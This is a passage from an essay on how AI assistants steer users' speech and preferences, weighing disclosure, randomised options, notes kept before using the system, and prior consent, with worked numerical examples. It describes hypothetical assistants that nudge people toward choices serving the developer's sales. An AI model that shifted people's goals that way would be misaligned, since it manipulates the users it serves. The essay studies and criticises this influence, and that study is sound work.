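Someone may object that accusing a system of steering makes no sense, because all help influences people and there is no neutral baseline. A friend who asks the speaker about her grandfather's jokes influences her speech. Even a blank page might influence it, by leading her to copy the structure of obituaries she has read. Kanwal and Tran say that systems which structure interaction "are never neutral". Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened without the system, but admit that this is hard to determine in practice. The speaker, for example, might have used a competitor's system instead.

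The objection shows that developers cannot aim for no influence, but it does not show that every influence is equally acceptable. Suppose 60% of speakers choose to describe home life when they use one version of an assistant, and 40% do when they use another. We can see that the versions influence people differently, and ask why the developer prefers the first, without knowing what percentage would be neutral. If the developer prefers it because people who write about home life buy more photo albums from the company, the speakers have grounds for complaint.

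A developer could disclose the influence, but Naaman's results suggest that this may not reduce it. Some people also accept effects they dislike. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI. The AI distorted how writers came across, for example by making them seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. This finding concerns how the writers appeared to others rather than what they came to think. Disclosure also depends on developers, because *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that outsiders can see little of how major providers configure their systems or how often they change them. Disclosure may still help people decide whether to use a system.

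Offering a range of options at least avoids pushing everyone towards the same one. Suppose an assistant shows each speaker three openings, and people choose whichever comes first half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the assistant randomises the order, each opening comes first for about 200 of 600 speakers, so none has an advantage overall, but the order still influences each speaker's choice. Bhat and colleagues found that people may also start from the system's ideas before developing their own, which a range of options does not prevent. Naaman avoids this by writing down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. The speaker could do the same to have a record of what she wanted before the system suggested anything.

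Such a record would also make the influence easier to reverse. A system could show the speaker her original notes a week later and ask whether she still prefers the new version. Letting her edit or delete the text is not enough, because someone whose goal has changed may not want to change it back. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 12 researchers who used language models, where some ideas for keeping control included choosing not to engage with the system at all. People can make that choice before their goals change, but afterwards they may see no reason to.

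Prior consent distinguishes opera from slot machines more directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes in preferences as well as outcomes. Suppose the student's original preferences value becoming an opera lover at 20 and becoming a gambler at −20. By those preferences, the opera plan is worth 2 + 20 = 22, more than the 18 from concerts, while the slot-machine plan is worth 2 − 20 = −18. This allows the system to teach her opera without allowing it to make every change that would leave her satisfied.

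Consent can create its own conflicts. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or leave her with no way to bind herself. She could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on how to cancel the rule, for example by waiting a day.

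Even so, consent only helps people who have some attitude to the change before it happens. The student knows that she would like to love opera. But the potter bought her wheel to make dishes and had never thought about whether she wanted to love throwing thin-walled bowls. If an AI teacher had led her to it, she could not have given specific consent beforehand, and by the time the teacher asked, she might already have loved it.
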